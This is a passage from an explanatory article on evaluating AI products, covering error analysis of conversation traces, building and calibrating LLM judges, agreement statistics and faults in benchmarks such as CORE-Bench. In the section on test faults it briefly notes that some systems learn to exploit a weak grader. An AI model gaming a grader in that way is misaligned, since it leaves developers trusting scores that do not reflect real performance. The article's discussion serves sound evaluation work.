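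Nine people are still enough to show that experienced developers can fail to foresee their own criteria. This also limits Airbnb's single decision-maker, who can settle whether "Nike" is acceptable but may answer differently after seeing another 50 outputs.

### Keeping scores comparable when criteria change

Teachers face the same difficulty when they mark essays. They notice a common mistake halfway through the pile, adjust the marking scheme and re-mark the earlier essays. Shankar and colleagues suggest something similar for evals. A team can number each version of its criteria, keep the outputs of every product version, and regrade the old outputs when the criteria change.

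Suppose the shop's old prompt passed 170 of 200 cases. The team then adds a criterion, that the reply must state the refund in euros, and tests a new prompt, which passes 165. The new prompt is better despite its lower score. When the team grades the old prompt's stored replies by the new criteria, only 152 pass, 13 fewer than with the new prompt.

Saberidokht, in *From weeks to a day*, describes software at Airbnb that reduces the work needed for such regrading. It stores every output and every judge's score, along with the judge's settings and the metric, so teams can apply a new metric to old outputs without regenerating them. More than half of the outputs from competing versions were identical, and identical outputs can share a score.

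Storing scores also removes some noise. The same judge's scores on the same data varied by about 1% between runs, and the team was looking for improvements of only 1 to 3%. A stored score stays the same from one comparison to the next, though it may still be wrong.

Regrading cannot correct for criteria that favour one version. If the team adds the rule about euros because it liked the new prompt's replies, the old prompt will do worse. The team can reduce this risk by mixing replies from both versions and hiding which version produced each one while it settles the criteria. It should also set the pass mark before it counts the results.

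### Growing the test set along with the prompt

Another response to drift is to develop the test set alongside the prompt instead of finishing it first. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026; first posted in 2025) describes a tool for doing this. The tool proposes inputs that the current prompt may handle badly. When a user marks a result as wrong and gives a reason, the tool generates three similar cases to check whether the reason holds there too. It then suggests a change to the prompt and reruns all the cases collected so far.

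Sixteen people recruited through South Korean university mailing lists, all with some background in AI, tried it. They wrote instructions for a model that moderated comments, once for a campus forum and once for restaurant reviews. Each person used the full tool for one task and a plain prompt editor for the other, in varying order, with up to ten minutes per task. Afterwards they labelled 20 real comments as acceptable or problematic, and the researchers compared those labels with the model's decisions.

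With the full tool, participants ended up with 14.2 test cases on average, compared with 7.9 with the plain editor. About 52% of the cases exposed a failure at some point, compared with 27% with the plain editor. The model's decisions also matched the participants' labels better, with an average F1 score of 0.69 with the tool and 0.56 without it. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken flags.

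The comparison does not show that the growing test set caused the improvement. The plain editor lacked both the test set and the suggested changes to the prompt, and the suggestions alone could have helped. Participants also labelled the 20 comments after using each tool, so the tool may have shaped their opinions as well as their prompts. If someone adopted a distinction that the tool had suggested, both the prompt and the labels would reflect it, and the match would improve.

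In a simulation in the same paper, Lee and Kahng avoided the second problem by replacing the users with programs that followed fixed moderation rules, so the criteria could not drift. One round with the full method raised accuracy on the 20 comments from 0.40 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 without the written reasons and the similar cases. Over eight rounds, accuracy climbed to about 0.59 and levelled off. Collecting failures with reasons therefore seems useful even to a team that knows exactly what it wants, at least for yes-or-no decisions like these.

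### What trials of test-first programming found

Programmers have argued for decades about whether to write tests before code, and they have better evidence on the question than AI product teams do. Aranda (2012), in *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development*, reviews one of the best-known studies, a 2008 paper by Nagappan and colleagues. Three Microsoft teams and one IBM team that used test-driven development had 40–90% fewer pre-release defects per line of code than similar teams that did not. Managers estimated that initial development took 15–35% longer.

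The teams were more closely matched than in many case studies. According to InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009), the two teams in each pair worked on the same product, with the same programming languages and under the same senior manager. But nobody assigned the teams at random. Aranda notes that the Microsoft teams had chosen the method themselves, and teams that volunteer for extra testing may be more careful in other ways.

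The benefit might also come from working in short cycles rather than from writing the tests first. Programmers who write tests first usually test every few minutes, whereas many of the comparison groups in this research wrote all their code before testing any of it. In *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the two effects. They recorded 39 professional programmers at two companies and analysed 82 completed tasks, measuring how long the cycles lasted, how much their length varied, and how often the test came first.

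Code quality was higher when cycles were short and similar in length. Whether the test or the code came first made no important difference. Fucci and colleagues observed these habits rather than assigning them, so better programmers may simply have worked in shorter cycles. Their statistical model also left more than 85% of the variation in quality unexplained.

*A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar result about order by combining 12 controlled experiments with a total of 411 students and professionals. Both methods used short cycles and differed only in whether the tests or the code came first. People new to test-driven development did slightly better when they wrote the tests last, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The experiments cannot show how experts would do.

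None of these studies involved a language model, and the results are also hard to transfer because Fucci and colleagues gave participants a fixed list of requirements at the start of their programming tasks. They note that writing tests first might help more when requirements are unclear, because it can reveal missing or mistaken ones. The shop's requirements are unclear, so writing a test may show its team, before the assistant improvises an answer, that nobody has decided what to do about a blender that arrived as a gift.

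The advice to work in short steps transfers better, with one adjustment. The shop's scores vary between runs, so if a new sentence in the prompt fixes two replies out of 200, the improvement won't be visible in the total. After a small change, the team should first rerun the questions that the change was meant to fix, several times each, and then run the full set to check whether other replies got worse.

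## Nurture Boss: finding what to fix by reading conversations

Nurture Boss, a real start-up, studied its own customers' conversations much as the fictional team in Airbnb's example reads 100 replies and sorts the failures. Nurture Boss makes an assistant for companies that manage apartment buildings. People looking for a flat contact the assistant by text message, email, web chat or phone, and it answers their questions and books tours.

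*A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes the case of Nurture Boss, where Husain was a consultant. The developers had been changing the prompt, trying a few inputs and releasing the change if the replies looked good. Then the founder, Jacob Carter, and his team built a simple viewer that showed each conversation on one screen, with a box for notes. This took a few hours with an AI coding assistant, according to *A pragmatic guide to LLM evals for devs* (Husain, 2025).

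The team wrote notes on dozens of conversations, sorted the notes into groups and counted them. Three groups made up more than 60% of all the problems:

- Conversation flow, such as awkward replies and lost context.
- Handoffs, where the assistant failed to pass a customer to a human.
- Rescheduling, where it struggled with dates.

When customers wrote things like "let's schedule a tour two weeks from now", the assistant failed 66% of the time. The team sorted the date errors by type, wrote tests for them and worked on fixes. The success rate rose from 33% to 95%.

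According to *Hamel Husain's Guide to AI Quality with Error Analysis and Claude Workflows* (Vo, 2025), at least one of the date errors happened because the assistant could not work out what "tomorrow" meant without the current date in its prompt.

### Error analysis step by step

Husain calls this procedure error analysis. He and Shankar demonstrate it on Nurture Boss's anonymised traces in a podcast, *How to Master AI Evals*. To start, a person who knows the product reads about 100 traces and notes anything that went wrong in each.

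In one trace, a customer asked for a one-bedroom flat whose bathroom was not connected to the bedroom. The assistant offered three flats that ignored this request, promised to check, and did nothing more. It also formatted its reply in Markdown, which shows up in a text message as stray asterisks and brackets. Husain noted these faults in a few words and moved on. He estimates about 30 seconds per trace and advises against looking for causes at this stage.

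Another conversation failed, though it looks like a success to anyone who doesn't know the product. The assistant suggested a virtual tour to a customer in California, the customer agreed, and the assistant confirmed the booking. But the building offers no virtual tours, so the software booked an in-person visit. When the customer asked to change the date, the software booked a second visit without canceling the first.

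Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, recommend that beginners mark only the first failure in each trace, because it often causes the later ones. Vo gives the example of a customer who wrote, "What's up to four month rent?" The assistant assumed the question was about special offers when it should have asked what the customer meant, and the misunderstanding shaped the rest of the conversation.

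Counting only the first failure in each conversation undercounts failures that tend to come late, such as handoffs. If the assistant misreads a date and then ignores a request for a human, only the date error counts. Once the team fixes the date errors, handoff failures may seem to increase. After a major fix, the team therefore needs to recount failures in fresh traces.

Next, the reader groups the notes into failure modes. Husain had about 40 errors from his 100 traces, and asked Claude to propose five or six categories. Some were too vague to use, such as "capability limitations". Shankar judges a category by whether another person could label conversations with it, so she prefers "date formatting error" to "temporal issues". She also recommends a "none of the above" option, since notes placed there may reveal a missing category.

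Nurture Boss's "rescheduling" group may have been too broad, since it seems to cover both misread dates and double bookings. Adding the current date to the prompt would help with misread dates, but double bookings would continue until the software could move an existing appointment.

The appliance shop could do the same with its own conversations. Suppose the head of customer support reads 100 and finds something wrong in 40. She groups her notes and gives each failure mode a harm score from 1 to 10:

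| Failure mode | Examples of her notes | Conversations | Harm | Conversations × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline | "Day 27, told it was too late"; "took 'last Friday' to mean today" | 14 | 3 | 42 |
| Fee missing | "Said returns are free"; "didn't mention the 10%" | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| No handover to a colleague | "Asked for a person twice"; "burnt by a kettle, got a link to the manual" | 6 | 10 | 60 |
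| Broken formatting | "Link full of brackets on a phone" | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| None of the above | "Replied in German" | 3 | – | – |

Failed handovers rank third by frequency but first when she allows for harm. With a harm score of 5 instead of 10, they would drop to third. The scores are judgements, so the team should discuss them openly. The counts are also uncertain. The formula in Yan's later post shows that 14 cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 21%, so the team shouldn't put much weight on the difference between 14 and 12.

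Some problems can be fixed without an eval. If the prompt never mentions that text messages can't display Markdown, the team can just add a sentence saying so. Carter found so much to fix by reading conversations that he put off building most evals.

Carter's developers divided the conversations among themselves, according to the newsletter version of *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Building eval systems that improve your AI product*, instead recommend that most small and medium-sized companies have a single subject expert do the reading, to keep the judgements consistent. Dividing the work is faster, but one reader may pass a conversation that another would fail. A team that wants to divide it could first have everyone read the same 20 conversations and compare their judgements.

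### Open coding, axial coding and when to stop

The procedure comes from grounded theory, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss published in 1967. They wanted researchers to develop explanations from interviews and field notes instead of only testing theories chosen in advance. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), which applies the method to errors by models that read text in images, describes its main steps. In open coding, researchers give each observation a short descriptive label. In constant comparison, they refine the existing categories by checking new observations against them. In axial coding, they group related labels into broader categories.

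Husain's free notes are a kind of open coding, and his grouping is a simple kind of axial coding. Axial coding, in the fuller version Strauss later developed with Juliet Corbin, also connects each category to its conditions and consequences. Product teams mostly wait to do this until they test a suspected cause. They also count the cases in each category, which is not the aim of grounded theory.

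Grounded theorists stop collecting data when new material no longer changes their categories, which they call theoretical saturation. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, use the same rule, with a minimum of 100 traces. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of faulty code repairs by AI agents, used a stricter rule and ended coding only after two consecutive batches of 50 traces produced no new codes.

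*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls the figure of 100 traces "an unmeasured protocol choice". That is fair, but the calculation from the Airbnb example gives some idea of what 100 traces can reveal. For a failure that affects a share p of conversations, the chance that a random sample of n misses it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure affects 3% of conversations, a random sample of 100 has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of missing it. To keep that chance at 5% for a failure that affects a fraction p of conversations, the team needs a sample of roughly 3/p, or 300 conversations when p is 1%.

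These figures are a little optimistic. A reader who sees only one example of a failure may dismiss it as a one-off. The chance of seeing at most one case of the 3% failure in 100 conversations is 19%. If the product has ten independent kinds of failure, each at 3%, the chance of missing at least one kind completely is 39%.

A team that stops after 20 conversations with nothing new may still have missed a failure. By the same formula, a failure that occurs in 3% of conversations has a 54% chance of not appearing in any of those 20.

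### Complaints or a random sample

Reading complaints is a quicker way to find failures, since nearly every one describes a problem, but it can mislead you about which failures are most common, because customers complain about some more than others. Suppose that in 10,000 conversations the shop's assistant wrongly tells 600 customers that they can't return something, and ignores 200 requests for a human. Most of the customers who are wrongly refused believe the assistant, so only 2% of them complain, compared with 30% of those whose requests are ignored. The shop receives 12 complaints about wrong refusals and 60 about ignored requests, so ignored requests seem five times as common as wrong refusals when they are actually a third as common.

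Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, point out weaknesses in other methods too. A model that flags likely failures is biased towards familiar kinds, and an unusually slow or long conversation may have nothing wrong with it. They recommend including some random traces in every batch, and the shop can base its counts on the random ones.

They now suggest that an AI agent sort the traces into clusters and pick a diverse sample of about 100. A diverse sample is more likely to include rare kinds of conversation, which helps the team discover failures. But, as with Yan's half-and-half sample, the team can't use it to estimate how often failures happen in use, and the 5% calculation doesn't apply.

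A product with no users yet has no traces to sample. For Rechat's assistant, Husain had a model write questions from the 64 possible combinations of four features, four situations and four types of customer. He advises generating only the questions, because model-written answers would reproduce the model's own faults. A team can learn from these questions how the product fails, but how often each failure appears depends on which questions the team chose to generate.

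### How strong the evidence is

Husain does not say how many cases the date test had. If the team used the same cases before and after, and rounded to whole percentages, the smallest test that fits his figures has 21 cases, with 7 correct before and 20 after. Even with so few cases, chance alone would be unlikely to produce that improvement, but the 95% confidence interval for the new success rate would run from about 76% to nearly 100%.

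A bigger problem is that the score on these cases is not the success rate in real conversations. In *A pragmatic guide to LLM evals for devs*, Husain writes that the team brainstormed ways customers might mention dates, including awkward ones, which is a sensible way to build a regression test. But if the developers kept adjusting the prompt until the cases passed, the 95% is also likely to be higher than the success rate on new cases, and Husain mentions no held-out set.

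The case also doesn't show how much the product as a whole improved. If one conversation in ten involves a date, for example, raising the success rate on dates from 33% to 95% would correct the dates in about 6% of all conversations. Husain gives no figures for tours booked or customer satisfaction.

Three groups held over 60% of the problems, but this is less striking than Husain suggests. When a team sorts problems into six groups, the largest three always contain at least half of them. Defining the groups more broadly raises that share further without making any problem easier to fix.

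There was no control group. This matters less for the date errors, because an assistant that doesn't know today's date can't work out "two weeks from now", and supplying the date removes an obvious obstacle. It matters more for Husain's general claim that error analysis gives the highest return of any activity in AI development. Testing that claim would require similar teams that spent the same hours on something else, such as trying a better model or interviewing customers. Husain also chose this case from among his clients.

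In this case, a few hours of reading conversations revealed faults that a general "helpfulness" score would not have identified, and some were easy to fix.

### Letting a model read the conversations

*What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (August 2025), from Husain's site, advises teams never to delegate the first reading to a model. It allows models to propose groups afterwards, but warns that one might group "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as "login issues", although they need different fixes. Bakshi (2025), in *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader*, recalls that when ChatGPT grouped notes during Husain and Shankar's course, it left out the category for failure to use a tool.

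Models had already done better in research on coding other kinds of text. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), four evaluators preferred a model's codes to people's 61% of the time, without knowing which were which. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) found that six open-source models earned higher ratings than people on easy sentences, but people did better on complex ones.

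Liu (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, gave five AI systems and three trained people the same list of 72 codes to apply to 2,560 messages from teachers. Liu measured agreement as the number of codes two coders shared divided by the number either had used. It averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models. Despite the lower agreement, an expert who compared 855 pairs without knowing their source preferred the human codes 51.5% of the time and the models' 48.5%, a difference that chance could explain. A model's reading of a conversation may therefore be reasonable even when it differs from that of the shop's head of support.

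Liu's coders had a ready-made list of categories, whereas people doing error analysis have to discover their own. They also need facts from outside the conversation, such as whether a building offers virtual tours. A team can give a model these facts, but only if the team realises they matter.

Husain and Shankar's advice changed as models improved. They now recommend that a person annotate at least 30 traces without a model's help, because early suggestions from a model can bias the reader. An agent then searches the remaining traces for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that also chooses which trace to show next and updates the categories as the person reads.

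In September 2026, Husain tried Anthropic's new eval tool on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. In *Claude’s new auto eval tool* (2026), he calls it the best he has seen at finding problems in a single pass, including problems with handoffs, formatting and voice calls. He objected that it prompted him to choose an eval before he had read any conversations, so he couldn't tell whether the suggested failure was real or important. Draisma argues instead, in *Build your first eval in Claude Code with LangWatch (step by step)*, that the case for human-led error analysis before any evals "holds less now" because a capable model can produce a working first version. LangWatch sells the software used in that guide.

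Models can also check existing labels. For *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), a study of agents that look for security flaws, researchers had gpt-6-astra compare the automatic labels on 200 traces with the written definitions. The model found that the labels often made the same mistake, recording an agent's search for evidence of a particular flaw as general reading of the code. One of the researchers still classified the causes of the 67 failed runs by hand.

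The shop can find out how much a model would miss by having it read the same 100 conversations as the head of support, with neither seeing the other's notes. Suppose she finds 40 faulty conversations and the model finds 36, and a check confirms that all of them are faulty. If 30 are on both lists, the two have found 46 between them. Ecologists use two overlapping counts like these to estimate the size of an animal population. Their method gives 40 × 36 / 30 = 48 faulty conversations, so about two probably escaped both readers. The estimate assumes that the two readers miss faults independently, but subtle faults are likely to escape both, so the true number is probably higher.

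## Honeycomb: checking that the grader measures the right thing

A team can learn which failures to track by reading conversations, but it also has to grade hundreds of new outputs after every change. Honeycomb, which sells software for investigating faults in computer systems, used an LLM judge to grade the outputs of its Query Assistant, which turns plain-English questions into database queries. Code catches only some of the failures, because a query can run without an error and still answer the wrong question.

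Husain's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (2024) describes how he built the judge with Phillip Carter, Honeycomb's expert on what makes a good query (not the Carter who founded Nurture Boss).

### Building a judge from one expert's verdicts

Carter marked each query as good or bad and wrote a critique explaining why. One user asked for an hourly count, and the assistant wrote a query that covered only one hour. The query counted the right thing, but a single hour can't show an hourly pattern, so Carter marked it bad. Another user wanted to see the slowest request, and the query returned the longest duration over time without identifying the request.

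Husain put examples like these in the judge's prompt, each with the user's question, the query, the critique and the verdict. He also described Honeycomb's query language in the prompt and told the judge to write its own critique before giving a verdict. He wants critiques detailed enough for a new employee to follow. In his consulting work, he has often seen example critiques raise agreement between judge and expert by 15–20%.

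Next, Husain sent Carter a spreadsheet of queries with the judge's critiques and verdicts. Carter added his own critiques and verdicts, and Husain used them to revise the prompt. After three rounds, the judge and Carter agreed on more than 90% of the queries.

Some of that convergence may have come from Carter moving towards the judge. He said the judge's critiques made him realise he had been inconsistent on certain edge cases, which is a form of criteria drift. He could also see the judge's verdicts while writing his own, and a plausible critique can sway a reader. The appliance shop could run a stricter test by having its head of customer support grade 100 new replies before she sees the judge's verdicts.

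### Why raw agreement misleads

If 90 of those 100 replies are good, a judge that passes everything will agree with her 90% of the time without finding a single failure. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two graders, allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader passed its usual share of outputs but chose them at random. For the judge that passes everything, both are 0.9, so kappa is 0. At Honeycomb, about half the queries were failures. If the judge also failed about half, pₑ was about 0.5, and 90% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.8.

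Kappa does not show which kind of mistake the judge makes. A judge that passes ten bad replies and one that fails ten good ones can have the same kappa, but the first hides problems from the shop while the second sends its developers after problems that don't exist. The team therefore needs two numbers:

- The true pass rate (TPR) is the share of good replies that the judge passes.
- The true fail rate (TNR) is the share of bad replies that the judge fails.

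The judge that passes everything has a true positive rate (TPR) of 100% and a true negative rate (TNR) of 0%.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing the judge with the highest Youden's J, which is TPR + TNR − 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Unlike raw agreement or kappa, it does not depend on how common failures are in the sample. They compare two judges on 1,000 outputs, 83 of which broke a safety policy. The kappas below are calculated from their counts.

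| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge B scores higher than judge A on both raw agreement and kappa, but it misses 36 of the 83 violations. Collot and colleagues prefer judge A because it has a higher J. The difference a judge measures between two versions is the real difference multiplied by J. If a new version lowers the violation rate by ten percentage points, judge A measures a drop of about six points and judge B about five.

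The example overstates A's advantage, though. A's extra false alarms also make its scores noisier, which nearly cancels the advantage at this violation rate, so the two judges would be about equally good at detecting a small change. In 100,000 simulated choices between judges, picking by J identified the better judge for ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 68% for picking by raw agreement. J is the better default, but a team should also consider how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

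### Correcting the pass rate

The two rates also let the team correct the judge's score. The judge passes most of the good replies and, by mistake, some of the bad ones:

observed rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × (1 − TNR)

Rearranging gives

true rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. Suppose the shop's judge has a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.60, and passes 73% of the replies. The true rate is (0.73 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.33 / 0.55, or 60%. Out of every 100 replies, the judge passes 57 of the 60 good ones and 16 of the 40 bad ones.

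This judge overstates the pass rate when the true rate is below about 89% and understates it when the true rate is above that. If the true rate rose from 60% to 95%, the judge's score would rise only from 73% to 92%.

The correction is only as good as the estimates of TPR and TNR, which come from replies that a person has also graded. With n replies graded by the judge alone, and m₁ good and m₀ bad replies graded by both, the standard error of the corrected rate θ is approximately

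√[ p(1 − p)/n + θ² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ ] / (TPR + TNR − 1)

where p is the observed rate. Suppose the head of support grades 100 random replies, finds 60 good and 40 bad, and the judge grades another 2,000. The corrected estimate is 60%, give or take 13 points at 95% confidence. Her 100 grades alone would give 60%, give or take 10 points, so the team would do better to ignore this judge. If its TPR and TNR were both 0.95, the margin would shrink to about 5 points, and the 2,000 automatic grades would be worth having.

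Lee and colleagues tested whether real judges are accurate enough to beat human grades alone. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven judges was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another comparison of chatbot answers, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so a team can't assume that a judge suited to one task will suit another.

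The formula also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the replies it grades as on the replies used to measure those rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers. The researchers had measured the judge's errors on pairs that involved AI reviewers and assumed that the same rates held for pairs of human reviewers, which they call "a plausible but untested assumption". The shop would make a similar assumption if it measured its judge's errors on questions about returns and used the judge on questions about repairs.

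### How reliable judges are now

Models have improved much since Honeycomb built its judge in 2024, and the best now match people's grades closely when the criteria are factual. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), three graduate students and GPT-5.6-Sol graded four leading models' answers to questions about little-known facts. GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with the students on 90–93% of the answers, with kappas from 0.82 to 0.88, and ranked the four models in the same order. It slightly overestimated all four models' scores, by 1.4 percentage points on average. The largest overestimate, two points, was for its own answers, but one small difference is weak evidence of bias.

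Matters of taste are harder to grade. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the reference labels 96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.88. On MT-Bench, where people chose the chatbot answer they preferred, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at only 0.51, although its raw agreement was 85%.

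Chance agreement can't explain all of that gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure excludes and the kappa seems to include. People also disagree with each other about which answer is better, which limits how well any judge can do.

A judge's rank on one benchmark was a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Consistent verdicts are also weak evidence that a judge is good, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were highly consistent over repeated runs, but both strongly favoured answers in a particular position. A team that uses side-by-side comparisons can run each pair in both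 orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Bias towards longer answers is less of a worry than it used to be, as none of the 21 judges showed more than a negligible preference for them.

The judge's written reasons can expose other faults. While preparing the tests in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), researchers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning often contradicted the score it returned. They didn't see this in the other models they tried, including the smaller Haiku 4.5, and used Opus 4.5 in place of Sonnet. A team that stores only scores would miss this kind of contradiction.

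Anthropic recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. For example, the shop's judge may see that the assistant promised a refund but not whether the order qualified for one. If it answers "Unknown" instead of guessing, a person can look up the order.

### Pass or fail, or a scale

Carter marked each reply only as pass or fail, and Husain advises teams to start the same way. He objects to a scale of 1 to 5 mainly because nobody can say what separates a 3 from a 4, so graders draw the line in different places. A company using a scale also has to decide at some point which scores are good enough, which is itself a pass-or-fail decision. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of passing replies is also easier to interpret than a rise of half a point on a five-point scale. Graders can use the critique to record whatever the verdict leaves out.

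However, a team that watches only the pass rate will miss problems that critiques point out in passing responses. In one of Husain's examples, an assistant cancels a customer's flight without first asking for confirmation. The critique calls this a "critical oversight", but the verdict is a pass because the assistant did what the customer asked.

Anthropic argues for partial credit on tasks with several parts. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. If the grader gives both the same failing score, the team can't see that the agent is improving.

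There is also some evidence that people rate machine-written text more consistently on finer scales, from earlier research cited in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's own experiment, 12 graduate students and six models graded 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. People and models agreed most closely on the 0–5 scale and least closely on 0–10. Graders could use fractions on every scale, so 0–10 offered no finer distinctions than 0–5, and the range of numbers alone seems to have affected how they graded. The best scale varied between tasks.

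Li and colleagues didn't test pass-or-fail verdicts, so their results can't settle the argument with Husain. Their six models were also older and ran without extended reasoning.

For most product teams, several pass-or-fail checks are a good compromise. The shop could check separately whether the assistant identified the problem, verified the customer and processed the refund. An assistant that does only the first two gets credit for them, and graders don't have to decide whether that deserves a 3 or a 4. The team can still require all three before it counts a conversation as a success. Scales remain useful for qualities such as tone, where a reply can improve without there being an obvious point at which it passes. They work best when the team writes an example for each score.

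### Faults in the test itself

Even a perfectly accurate judge can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, rose from 42% to 95% after changes to both the scaffold and the benchmark. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions so that it can work as an agent. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports that replacing the benchmark's standard scaffold with Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score to 78%. Correcting faults in the tasks and the grading added the other 17 points.

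The grading fault came from how the benchmark's developers allowed for small variations. They had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a range calculated from those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range was almost zero, and the grader rejected answers that differed only in rounding. Other tasks had vague instructions that allowed more than one reasonable answer. The developers regraded eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth because its original paper relied on a dataset that was no longer online.

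These faults went unnoticed while the agents were weak. The best agent scored about 20% when the developers created the benchmark, and most of its failures were real. As agents improved, they solved more tasks, sometimes by valid methods that the developers hadn't expected, and faulty grading caused a growing share of the remaining failures. The shop should expect the same, so once its assistant passes 95% of a test set, someone should check the last few failures by hand before trying to fix the assistant.

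Checking only the failures biases the score, because corrections can only raise it. Graders also pass responses that should fail. Kapoor mentions that TauBench, a test of customer service agents, once counted empty responses as successes. The team should therefore read some of the passes too, especially since some systems learn to exploit a weak grader.

Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, found a defect in a test harness by examining a good result. A newer model had beaten its predecessor by nine points on a data analysis test. Before reporting this to Anthropic's researchers, Buleandra read the traces and saw that the newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a database query returns. That is often good practice, but here it also happened to avoid the defect. After Buleandra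 fixed the harness, much of the gain disappeared.

The nine-point gap reflected a real difference in behaviour, so running the test more times would only have made the team more confident in the wrong explanation. The traces showed why the older model was losing points.

A change in formatting can have the same effect. In *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up*, a Claude Haiku model appeared to write better code when its instructions had more typos. The typos had brought the layout of the model's answers closer to the format the grader expected. When the researchers counted the code in every block of each answer, the improvement disappeared.

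### What this means for comparing models

A fault in the test would matter less if it cost every model the same number of points. The CORE-Bench results show that it may not. These are the scores that Kapoor reports from before the grading repairs:

| Model | Standard scaffold | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
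| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 beat the newer Opus 4.5 by nine points with the standard scaffold but lost to it by 36 points with Claude Code. Kapoor is not sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or the standard scaffold's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

The second explanation applies equally to a prompt that the shop tuned for its old model. Before rejecting a new model, the team should spend a day or two adapting the prompt to it. For a fair comparison, the team should put the same effort into the old model's prompt.

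The shop should rerun or regrade both versions after every repair to a test and after any change to the judge's model or instructions, just as it should when its criteria change. Opus 4.5's 95% includes answers that people regraded by hand, so comparing it with another model's uncorrected score would favour Opus 4.5.

Even when the same judge grades both models, the comparison can be wrong if the judge misses more of one model's mistakes. Suppose the shop's old and new models each give good replies 80% of the time, and the judge passes 95% of good replies from both. It catches 90% of the old model's bad replies but only 70% of the new one's, because the new model writes more convincingly. The new model then scores 82% and the old one 78%, even though they give good replies equally often.

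*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two LLM judges scored it 12 to 13 points lower. Applying the correction formula with one shared set of error rates widened that false gap to 22 and 33 points. The judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09 and 0.18), but they did much better on Qwen's. The formula divides by J, which magnifies any mismatch between the assumed error rates and the judge's real ones.

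These were small models with mediocre judges, and a current leading model would probably do better on the same questions. The remedy for any judge is to measure its TPR and TNR separately on each model's outputs. Fiedler also tried a method that starts from people's grades of each model's answers and uses the judge only to adjust them. This method correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, although it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points.

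Checking the judge on both models doubles the number of replies to grade by hand. The shop can save some of that work by starting with the questions where the judge passed one model's reply and failed the other's, since these account for the whole difference in the score. If the head of support finds that the judge was wrong about many of them, the team has good reason to distrust the comparison. She should still grade a random sample from each model, because the judge may also have passed two bad replies to the same question.

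## A controlled experiment: general prompt advice that helped one task and harmed another

A team with an accurate grader still has to decide whether a difference between two scores is more than chance. In 2026 Daniel Commey tested common prompt advice on two small language models and published the counts for every version. Some of the differences are far too large to be due to chance, but others, including one that Commey describes as a drop, could easily be.

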